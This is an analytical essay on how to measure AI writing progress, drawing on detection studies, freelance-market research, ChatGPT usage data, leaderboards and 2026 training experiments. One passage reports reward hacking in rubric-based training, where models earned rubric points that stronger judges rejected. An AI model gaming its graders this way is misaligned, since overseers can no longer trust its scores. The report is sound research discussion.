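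AI judges may do much worse when the other side is trying to pass as human. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. This result could reflect a bias toward answering "human" as much as a poor ability to tell AIs from people, because a judge who calls everyone human will never identify an AI.

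### Detection as a gauge of progress

Once judges do no better than chance at telling a model from a person, the test can't measure further improvement. A later model might be funnier, wiser or better informed, but even the best possible imitation would score 50%. Ordinary readers of short texts are already close to chance.

Testing how well an AI imitates people also rewards faults. The most successful prompt of 2023 told GPT-4 to misspell words, skip punctuation and be bad at maths. A version that asked for fewer spelling and grammar mistakes lowered the pass rate from 50% to 35%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models in the three-party test won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing what they knew. A model that answered a hard maths question instantly would reveal that it was an AI, although the same ability would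 count as progress on other tests.

Writing can pass as human without being good. In *The Pure Poet*, readers were poor at telling whether a literary text had been continued by a person or by GPT-2, a model from 2019, but they still rated GPT-2's continuations as less well written, less interesting and less inspiring. An AI can also be persuasive and still be easy to detect. The AI persuaders that beat elite debaters wrote faster than any human can type, so an alert judge could have spotted them easily.

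People who prepare a test can change the result by choosing what judges see. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) reports an experiment in which researchers paid judges for correctly telling GPT-2's poems from people's. The judges failed when the researchers had picked GPT-2's best poems, but succeeded when its poems were a random sample.

Judges also change, which can raise or lower the detection rate. People may learn a model's habits and detect its writing more often, while new models may drop those habits and leave judges relying on clues that no longer work. Using the latest AI model as the judge doesn't solve this. Desai and colleagues' results show that AI detectors have improved quickly, so detection could get easier from one year to the next even if AI prose had become more human. As with quality ratings, retesting old texts each year would show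 how much of any change came from the judges.

Detection rates are most useful as a direct measure of how easily a machine can pass as a person online. They can also show how much a dislike of AI could have affected a panel's blind quality ratings. This effect is most likely among frequent AI users because they recognise AI texts most often.

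## Freelance demand and usage shares as evidence

A company that stops hiring copywriters and starts using a chatbot has made a judgement about AI writing. What people pay for and keep using shows what they value, which economists call revealed preference. These choices can show preferences that surveys miss. For example, readers rate stories lower when they are labelled as AI-written, but people who say they dislike AI writing may still choose it when the alternative costs money.

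Researchers have looked for evidence of AI progress in freelance marketplaces, where clients post writing jobs, and in AI companies' records of what people use chatbots for. Both cover far more people than a panel of readers can, but neither measures quality directly.

### The difference-in-differences method

Comparing the number of writing jobs before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 isn't enough, because demand for freelancers rises and falls for many reasons. Researchers therefore compare writing with work that ChatGPT couldn't do. In this invented example, the comparison group is manual work such as video editing:

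| Job posts per month | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Manual work | 500 | 600 | +20% |

If writing had grown as fast as manual work, there would have been 1,200 writing jobs. The actual number was 25% lower:

effect = (writing after / writing before) / (manual after / manual before) − 1 = 0.9/1.2 − 1 = −25%

This method is called difference-in-differences. The number of jobs actually fell by only 100. The other 200 of the 300 missing jobs are growth that the method assumes would have happened without ChatGPT.

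Researchers can check whether the two kinds of work moved together before the release, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it. Suppose companies cut their marketing budgets in 2023 and gave up blog posts before videos. The method would count the lost blog posts as an effect of ChatGPT. It would also exaggerate the effect if companies saved money on writing and spent it on video editing, because ChatGPT would have caused some of the growth in the comparison group.

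### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest online freelance marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, those offering writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, compared with freelancers in less affected occupations. The 2% probably understates the change, because the researchers transformed the data in a way that approximates a percentage only for people with several jobs a month, and most freelancers had none in a typical month. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth.

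Studies that count job posts find larger effects. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% within eight months, relative to manual-skill jobs. They used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports separate falls from the same study of 30% for writing, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

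Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, studied more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 on a platform that asked to remain anonymous. They sorted the posts into 116 groups by the skills required, then used GPT-4o and their own judgement to label each group by what language models could do when ChatGPT came out:

- **Substitutable:** a non-expert with a language model could do the job about as well as an expert.
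- **Complementary:** the job still needed an expert, but a model could at least halve the time it took.
- **Unaffected:** a model could give only limited help.

Posts in the 12 substitutable groups, mainly writing and translation, ended up about 25% below the level they would have reached if they had followed the trend in the unaffected groups. The number of substitutable posts fell by only 7%, so much of this gap came from growth in the unaffected groups. The sharpest relative drops were for "About Us" pages (59%) and property writing (52%), while translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. Demand for complementary jobs did not change significantly overall, but demand for machine learning rose by 24% and demand for chatbot development nearly tripled.

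Hui and colleagues' figures are smaller partly because their data ended five months after ChatGPT's release and included only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, which left out writers who had closed their accounts.

Better AI doesn't always reduce demand for people. *AI and Jobs* (2023) counted completed jobs rather than job posts and found a fall in professional and business writing, but a rise in markets where AI mainly made freelancers more productive. A model that helps writers work faster could increase demand for them at first, and a later model could reduce it by doing the job alone. Demand would then rise and later fall even though AI improved steadily, so the size of a drop in demand isn't a simple measure of how well AI writes.

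### Did better models cause further drops?

These studies all end by September 2023. They can show that AI had become good enough to replace some freelance writing, but to measure progress they would need to show that demand fell further as models improved.

Demand for freelance writing did keep falling. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared job posts on Upwork with a sample of about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. (The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs.) Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. The table shows what happened over the following year:

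| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.5% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% | 10.2% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.0% |

The pattern across all types of work is less consistent. In 43 of 63 categories, work that was relatively common on ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, or work that was relatively rare on ChatGPT gained share. The other 20 categories showed the opposite.

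A continuing fall in freelance demand doesn't prove that models got better, because clients took time to adopt them. Suppose a model that never improves replaces half the writing jobs of every client who uses it. If 20% of clients use it in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third, demand falls to 10%, 20% and then 30% below its original level. Gradual adoption may have contributed to the actual fall, since Demirci and colleagues found that demand dropped more where the public was more aware that ChatGPT could do the work.

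Other causes could have contributed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of the research, warns that falls in AI-exposed work are hard to interpret if wider economic shocks caused some of them. It also cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment in Denmark, though that study covers employment in general and so is weak evidence about freelance writers. Companies may also want fewer articles for their websites if readers now get answers from chatbots.

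The kinds of jobs that disappear could be more informative than the total number. Teutloff and colleagues estimated the effect separately by how long clients expected a job to take. Converted to percentages, their results for substitutable work are:

| Expected length of job | Change in posts relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Under 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3–9 weeks | −13% |
| 9–18 weeks | −11% |
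| 18–52 weeks | −6% |

Only the drop for the shortest jobs was statistically significant. If later models could handle larger writing projects, demand for longer jobs should have started to fall too. Slow adoption alone wouldn't obviously make the decline spread to longer jobs, so repeating this analysis with data from 2024 to 2026 would test progress better than another estimate of the overall decline. The result would be roughly comparable to METR's measure of task length, with clients judging success.

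Another test would be whether firms that already paid for AI cut their freelance spending again soon after a much better model came out. A researcher could check this with the records used in *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which come from the expense-management company Ramp and show what each firm paid to freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic between 2021 and 2025. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none in the same quarter of 2025. Some of that fall would have happened without AI, because the study included only firms that were already using freelancers in early 2022 and so didn't count new buyers.

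### What people use ChatGPT for

Usage data is more up to date than most freelance data. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT covered 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% by June 2025, while practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29%.

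OpenAI has since released newer figures in Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. A language model sorts 1 million messages a month by topic, all from adults with individual accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these shares:

| Type of message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
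| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The fall in writing's share of messages doesn't show that ChatGPT became less useful for writing, because the number of writing messages can rise while their share falls. If users send 100 million messages a day, 36% of them about writing, and a year later send 500 million, 24% of them about writing, then daily writing messages have more than tripled, from 36 million to 120 million, while their share has fallen by a third. With the shares in the table, the number of writing messages would have fallen only if total messages had grown by less than 59% in over two years (34.1/21.4 = 1.59).

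Usage shares can be a poor guide to quality. Technical help, for example, lost about two-thirds of its share while AI made some of its fastest measured progress in coding. Many programmers probably moved to dedicated tools such as OpenAI's Codex, which the sample leaves out. The sample also leaves out business accounts, so if a marketing department moved from individual accounts to a company one, its writing requests would disappear from the data.

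A better model can also reduce the number of messages. If someone needed five messages to get a usable letter from an older model and needs two with a newer one, the same number of letters now takes 60% fewer messages. Counting finished documents would avoid this problem but would require knowing when a user was satisfied.

The mix of users has changed too, though this probably doesn't explain the fall in writing's share of use. Rijo reports that users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of messages in September 2026, up from 42.2% in July 2024. United Nations University says these users tend to use ChatGPT more for writing and practical guidance, so this change alone should have raised writing's share.

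Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work-related ChatGPT use in the United States in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). This suggests that people find the advice worth asking for, but they may not be able to tell whether it is good. In the Kenyan trial of an AI business mentor, owners of weaker businesses also asked for advice, but their businesses did worse than those of owners who got a standard guide.

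Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI, so independent samples would be a useful check. Epoch AI has built a ChatGPT Usage explorer from the metadata of 8.3 million messages, according to the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

### From demand to quality

People can switch to AI writing because it is cheap, even if it is worse. Suppose a product description from a freelancer costs $50 and is worth $80 to a shop, which leaves the shop $30 better off. An AI description is worth only $40. If it costs $15, the shop gains $25 and should hire the freelancer instead. If the price drops to $1.50 and the writing stays the same, the shop gains $38.50 and should switch to the AI.

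Real price differences may be as large as in this example. Stevens found that among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending came with only 3 cents of new spending on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group of firms. If some of the cuts had nothing to do with AI, replacing a dollar of freelance work cost more than these figures suggest. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Use could therefore rise quickly even if the best models stopped improving.

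The shop's switch still sets a minimum for the AI description's quality. At a price of $1.50, the description has to be worth at least $31.50 to beat the freelancer's. But this minimum is less than 40% of the value of the freelancer's work. Demand also has a ceiling effect, because once the shop has switched, its demand for freelancers can't fall any further. If the AI description later improved from $40 to $70 in value, the freelance data wouldn't change.

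Speed has a similar effect. A client who hires a freelancer has to write a job post, choose among applicants and wait for a draft, while a chatbot replies in seconds. For a job that takes an afternoon, the hiring may take longer than the writing. This could help explain why demand fell most for short jobs, and it makes job length a weaker measure of what models can do. Researchers could partly correct for this by studying clients who already have a regular freelancer and don't have to search for one.

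Clients may also care less about quality than they used to. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It measures how well freelancers' qualifications (skills, education, experience and reviews) and hourly rates each predicted who got work. In the types of work most exposed to AI, the importance of qualifications fell by about 7.8% relative to work with no exposure, while the importance of hourly rates rose by about 1.1%. Both effects grew over the study period.

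This could mean that AI had helped weaker freelancers produce work as good as the best, so clients no longer needed to pay for a strong record. Or clients may have settled for adequate work at a lower price. Hui and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. They found that a strong record didn't protect writers from losing work, which might suggest that AI could match even good writers. But they also note that the better freelancers charged more and hadn't cut their prices much, so these freelancers may have lost work because they were expensive.

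Habit makes continued use hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time. Returning to a product is better evidence of satisfaction than trying it once. But people also return because an app is already on their phone and has their old conversations, and they may keep using it after a rival becomes better.

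Some people use chatbots often because they want company. Someone who chats with a fictional character every evening may send more messages in a week than a novelist who asks for comments on a chapter, but this doesn't mean that the character's dialogue is better than the comments. This probably has little effect on ChatGPT's overall figures, because OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes self-expression as a niche use. It would matter much more for a service built around role-play, where a rise in use could reflect lonelier users or more attentive characters as easily as better fiction.

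Companies could learn more about quality by measuring what the writing achieves. A shop could randomly assign AI descriptions to half its products and human ones to the rest, then compare sales. It could repeat the test with each new model, keeping some of the original descriptions as a baseline. Customers would see only the text, so changes in the models' price and speed or in users' habits wouldn't affect the result. The test would cover only a narrow part of writing, how well product descriptions sell, but it would measure real purchases.

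## Deciding whether slow progress is real

On Arena's creative-writing board, the best model of November 2026 should win only about 56% of votes against the best model from a year earlier. A gain this small has at least four possible explanations, which predict different results if researchers change the judges, the prompts or the training.

### Four explanations for a small gain

Models may really have improved little, either because developers have no reliable signal to train them on or because companies know how to improve writing but spend their effort on code.

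Models may also have improved in ways that judges miss. For example, a hurried reader may not notice that a story now keeps track of which characters are in the room. A chatbot's default style may also hide what the model can do. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained readers rejected prompted AI prose but preferred GPT-4o's prose after fine-tuning. Finally, quality may have risen for some readers and fallen for others, so their votes cancel out.

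Suppose a newer model gets about half the votes against an older one. Three follow-up tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | Expert judges read the same texts | Both models get better prompts or fine-tuning | Researchers count each reader's votes separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little real improvement | Still close | Still close | Near 50% for most readers |
| Judges miss the improvement | Newer model ahead | Little change | Careful readers favour the newer model |
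| Default style hides ability | Still close | Newer model ahead | Near 50% for most readers |
| Readers want different things | Depends on the experts' taste | Depends on the new style | Some favour the newer model, others the older |

A default style can make progress look slower only if it hides more of newer models' ability than of older models'. If it lowers every model's score by the same amount, the gaps between the scores don't change.

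### How judge error shrinks a gain

Suppose the newer model writes the better text in a share p of pairs, and a judge picks the better text with probability q. The newer model gets the vote when it is better and the judge is right, or when it is worse and the judge is wrong:

observed win rate = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 0.75 and q is 0.6, the observed win rate is 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%. On Arena's scale, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, and a 55% win rate to a gap of 35.

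The same formula can be written in terms of the distance from 50%:

observed win rate − ½ = (2q − 1) × (p − ½)

A judge who is right 60% of the time therefore preserves only a fifth of the true margin. Detecting a margin one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many votes, or about 780 instead of about 31.

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate the true win rate from the share of votes. The year's 56% corresponds to a true win rate of 65% if Arena's voters are right 70% of the time, and 80% if they are right 60% of the time. Without knowing how accurate the voters are, researchers can't tell whether 56% reflects a small improvement or a large one.

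However, constant judge error can't flatten a rising curve, because each new model still gets 55% of the votes against the last. The curve flattens only if judges become less accurate, as in the earlier example of an AI grader.

If a direct comparison between the oldest and newest models shows a much smaller gap than the sum of the steps between them, that suggests judge error. Suppose that in a series of four models, each new model is better than the one before in 75% of pairs. Judges who are right 60% of the time would put 35 Elo points between neighbours, which adds up to 105 points between the oldest and the newest. If odds multiply along the chain, the newest is really better than the oldest at odds of 27 to 1, or 96% of the time. But in a direct comparison, the same judges would give it only 59% of the votes, a gap of 65 points. In practice, judges probably notice large differences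 more easily, so the mismatch may be smaller.

The calculation assumes that one text in each pair is better. If readers want different things, a 55% vote for the newer model may contain no mistakes. Researchers can test for this by asking each reader to judge many pairs. Readers who make random mistakes will each choose the newer model about 55% of the time, while among readers with settled tastes, some will mostly choose the newer model and others the older one.

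Prolific's *HUMAINE* leaderboard breaks preferences down by demographic group, so it can show whether, say, older and younger people prefer different models. It is based on 21,352 judgements of 27 models by more than 20,000 people. With about one judgement per person, it can't show whether an individual's taste is consistent.

### One pair of models on two boards

Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5 are almost tied on Arena's creative-writing board. On Hemingway-bench, where Surge AI has professional writers judge the texts, Fable 5 is well ahead. The predicted win rates assume that both boards use the 400-point scale:

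| | Arena creative writing | Hemingway-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,501 | 1,118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 | 1,046 |
| Gap | 3 | 72 |
| Predicted win rate for Fable 5 | 50.4% | about 60% |

It is tempting to conclude that professional writers see an improvement that Arena's voters miss. But several other things differ between the boards.

Sampling error probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the two boards. The published intervals on Hemingway-bench imply a gap of roughly 45 to 99 points. Arena's November page gives no intervals, but if each rating were uncertain by 18 points either way, as the leader's was in March, the Arena gap would probably still be under 30 points. This is only one pair, though, and anyone who searched both boards for disagreements would find some due to chance.

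Random voting on Arena doesn't explain the difference well either. To turn a 60% win rate into 50.4%, voters would have to be right only about 52% of the time. With voters that inaccurate, no model could get more than 52% of the votes against another. But the leader on Arena's board is 259 points above Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, which implies an 82% win rate. Voters may still be much less accurate when two models are closely matched.

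Arena lists both Claude models with a high reasoning setting, while Surge AI used the defaults. This may matter little, since the high setting adds only 7 points to Claude Opus 4.7's Arena rating. The ratings also come from different months, August for Hemingway-bench and November for Arena.

The prompts differ too, since Hemingway-bench includes business and everyday writing. But the two models are also nearly tied on Arena's overall text board, which also covers maths and coding, with 1,506 for Fable 5 and 1,505 for Opus 4.6. So their tie in creative writing isn't evidence that writing in particular is lagging.

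Some of the answers that voters judged as Fable 5's may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. But Opus 4.8 is about level with Opus 4.6 on Hemingway-bench, so it would have had to write almost nine in ten of Fable 5's answers on Arena to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely for stories.

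Arena and Hemingway-bench give largely similar results for older models. Opus 4.6 is 14 points above Gemini 3 Pro on Arena and 8 points below it on Hemingway-bench. The results differ much more for Fable 5, which leads Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points on Arena and 64 on Hemingway-bench. The professional writers who judge Hemingway-bench may have noticed a real improvement in Fable 5, or they may just like its style more than Arena's voters do.

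To settle this, both groups would have to judge the same texts. If the writers still chose Fable 5 about 60% of the time and the voters split evenly, the judges would explain the difference. If the groups agreed, the prompts or settings would explain it.

### Does writing depend on the skills that are improving?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the lack of progress is real. In *I wrote an AI textbook*, published on Interconnects, he describes using language models while writing a technical book. GPT-5.5 Pro found small typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude was a useful editor. But when asked to write a whole chapter, models produced muddled organisation, confusing wording and random conceptual errors. Well under 1% of the book came from AI.

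Lambert says that writing well "feels orthogonal" to most of the skills that are improving, meaning that progress in those skills does little to improve writing. Lambert's explanation is that writing is hard and lacks good training data. As evidence of stagnation, Lambert notes that some of the models best known for their writing, such as GPT-4.5 and Kimi K2, are now old.

The strongest objection is that Schapiro and colleagues found a close correlation between writing scores and general ability. Yin and colleagues also found that training a small model only on maths improved its conversation. Newer models have overtaken both of Lambert's examples. GPT-4.5 is 71st on Arena's creative-writing board, and Kimi K2 is 33rd of 35 on Hemingway-bench.

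Part of Lambert's argument still holds despite this objection. A correlation across hundreds of models, many of them small or old, doesn't show that the latest gains in maths carry over to writing. The boards also mostly test short pieces, while Lambert's main complaint is about chapters, where small errors add up. But one author's experience isn't a blind test, and an author's standards may rise while they write a book.

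Lambert also concedes that most people use models badly for writing. They ask for a poem and take the first answer, when they could have the model work for longer and get comments from other models before it replies. Lambert expects this to improve the results but not transform them. If it helped newer models much more than older ones, that would support the idea that the usual way of using models hides some of their ability.

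Lambert doesn't think companies are simply ignoring writing, but at least one has neglected it. According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing. He said it had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that he hoped later versions would write much better.

Later versions did improve. On Hemingway-bench, GPT-5.2 has 955 points, GPT-5.4 has 980, GPT-5.5 has 1,038 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,061. GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore beat GPT-5.2 about 65% of the time. Some of this gain may only make up for an earlier decline, but it shows that professional judges can see clear progress within a few model versions.

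### Has AI sped up only where answers can be checked?

Epoch AI tested in April 2026 whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths and an index of maths tests), two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

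The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although a program can score it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on these conditions. If so, developers have to train for a task to speed up progress on it, even when it has an answer key. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

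Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond maths and programming. The main objection to citing the study as evidence of a lag in writing is that it didn't measure writing, where progress may have sped up too.

Some Arena data measures maths and creative writing in the same unit: how often voters choose "both are bad" when two of the top 25 models meet. Peter Gostev, who works at Arena, reports in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) that the overall share fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 12% after OpenAI's first one, o1, and about 9% most recently. The share for maths started at around 25–27% and fell sharply, while the share for creative writing fell less.

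This is some of the most direct evidence that writing has lagged, but it has two weaknesses. Maths had more room to improve, since a category that starts at 15% can't fall by 20 points. The prompts also changed, and Gostev notes that harder requests can make voters less satisfied even as models improve. If people now ask for whole chapters where they once asked for limericks, the figures understate progress in writing.

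Gostev's other test, BullshitBench, makes it easier to rule out poor judging. It contains about 155 questions that make no sense, such as how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from its indentation style rather than the length of its variable names. A good answer rejects the question, and a judge can recognise that fairly easily. Claude models improved substantially around Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI's and Google's did not improve steadily, and more reasoning sometimes made a model worse. Gostev suspects that training rewards models for solving problems more than for noticing that a problem is nonsense. The results fit that explanation, and Claude's improvement suggests that developers can fix the weakness.

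### Can ability build up unseen?

Another argument is that models still fail at most hard-to-check work but may be getting steadily closer to succeeding. People who count only finished, usable results would then see no progress for years, followed by a sudden jump. Pass marks can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of the client with 20 requirements.

Training can make the jump steeper. In the method Li and colleagues used for stories, a model makes a group of attempts at the same task and learns from how each attempt's score differs from the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts per group, raising the chance of success on each attempt from 1% to 10% raises the share of groups with at least one success from 8% to 57%. A task can therefore look impossible to train on only because models are still too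 bad at it.

The strongest objection to this argument is that it can explain any flat curve, because a model that is about to succeed and one that will never succeed both score zero today. But researchers can test the argument now. If ability is building up, partial scores should rise before complete successes appear. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over the past year, which fits this prediction.

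The argument is weaker for fiction. Partial scores can rise while the whole story gets worse, as happened in Motwani and colleagues' training runs. Readers who compare two stories also don't apply a pass mark. A mediocre story can win more votes if it is better than last year's, so a threshold can't explain a flat curve on Arena.

### Training without an answer key in 2026

If writing has improved slowly because a signal is missing, supplying a good substitute should improve it. Several teams tried this in 2026 and usually measured large gains using AI graders, but fewer checked whether people also saw an improvement.

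Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can. As described earlier, annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's. They also preferred them, by 66.8% to 20.9%, to stories from a version trained by a standard method with a weaker reward model. A better reward signal therefore produced stories that readers thought were better, at least when the task was to continue a story from an outline.

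*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to continue stories. On a scale where the human author's own continuation scores 10, the model went from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model, Claude 5 Opus, scored 6.8. In a blind test against the untrained version, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation 19 times out of 20. That margin is too large to be luck, but they were judging their own model and may have recognised its style. The test included no other models, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the trained model to Claude.

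The gain in *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) was smaller. A model wrote drama scripts with and without a library of learned writing skills, and five blind readers, two of whom co-wrote the paper, preferred the version with the library in 49 of 75 judgements (65%). A professional screenwriter preferred the AI script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs, but someone choosing at random would pick the AI script at least that often about 30% of the time.

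Other studies used AI graders throughout. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write 1,000-word stories, using Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. Training on Claude's scores raised the stories' marks by 39 points out of 100. Training on the small model's own scores raised them by about 3 points, or 8% of that gain, before the stories started to get worse.

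This supports the idea that the quality of the signal limits progress, and suggests that improving the signal may not take many expert judgements. When Ye and Benton repeatedly fine-tuned the small grader on Claude's written feedback, they got about 80% of the full gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. But a human expert might not have liked the stories that Claude liked, and very long training on Claude's scores made the stories repetitive.

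Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tried to prevent such repetition. They trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human stories from AI ones, and gave the writer this reward:

reward = (1 if an AI grader prefers the story to a human one, otherwise 0) × (estimated chance that a person wrote it)

If the writer makes most of its stories ominous, the discriminator learns to treat an ominous tone as a sign of AI, and ominous stories get lower rewards. The discriminator read summaries of each story's plot, style and tone because it relied too much on length when it read the full text.

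With this method, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Training on the grader's verdict alone raised the win rate slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories were ominous, compared with 10% of human ones, and 30% were overwritten. Win rate alone would therefore have ranked the more monotonous model higher. No people judged the stories, so it is unknown whether readers would have noticed the gain.

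Training can also produce progress that isn't real. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger AI judges check the rubric points the models earned (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). The share of newly earned medical points that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

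Even the strong grader didn't solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included and rarely penalised mistakes.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) instead blame chatbots' default style, arguing that training them to be helpful assistants discourages the deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators that fiction often needs. They trained a model to expand a prompt into detailed plans and then into the text of a real book, and report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality.

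This result doesn't prove that the ability was already there, because training on whole books can teach new skills as well as remove old habits. Better results from a prompt alone would be clearer evidence. The prompts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study weren't enough to win over trained readers, but the models it tested date from 2024.

### Checklist for reading a flat curve

1. **Work out how large a gain the test could have missed.** A 52% win rate from 200 independent votes has an interval of about 45% to 59%, so the newer model could still be clearly better.

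2. **Compare the oldest and newest models directly.** Use the same prompts, comparable settings and the same judges, and check that each answer really came from the model on the label.

3. **Test the judges on pairs with a known answer.** For example, show them a good story beside a copy with a contradiction added. If they choose the intact story 70% of the time, use 0.7 as q to estimate the true win rate. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real differences in quality, in which case the true gain is larger still.

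4. **Replace pass marks with partial scores, and check that the whole improves too.** A rise in both suggests that ability is building up.

5. **Give both models a skilled user's prompt and time to revise.** If the newer model pulls ahead, its default behaviour was hiding some of its ability.

6. **Look at each reader's votes.** If some readers consistently choose the newer model and others the older one, report the groups separately.

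7. **Find out whether the developer tried to improve writing.** A company that concentrated on code for a year says little about what training could achieve. Look at its next few models and at its competitors' models.

8. **Accept that progress is slow if the newer model still doesn't pull ahead.** That conclusion applies only to the kind of writing and the readers in the test. To learn whether a missing training signal is the cause, train a model with a better signal and have people who played no part in the training judge the results.
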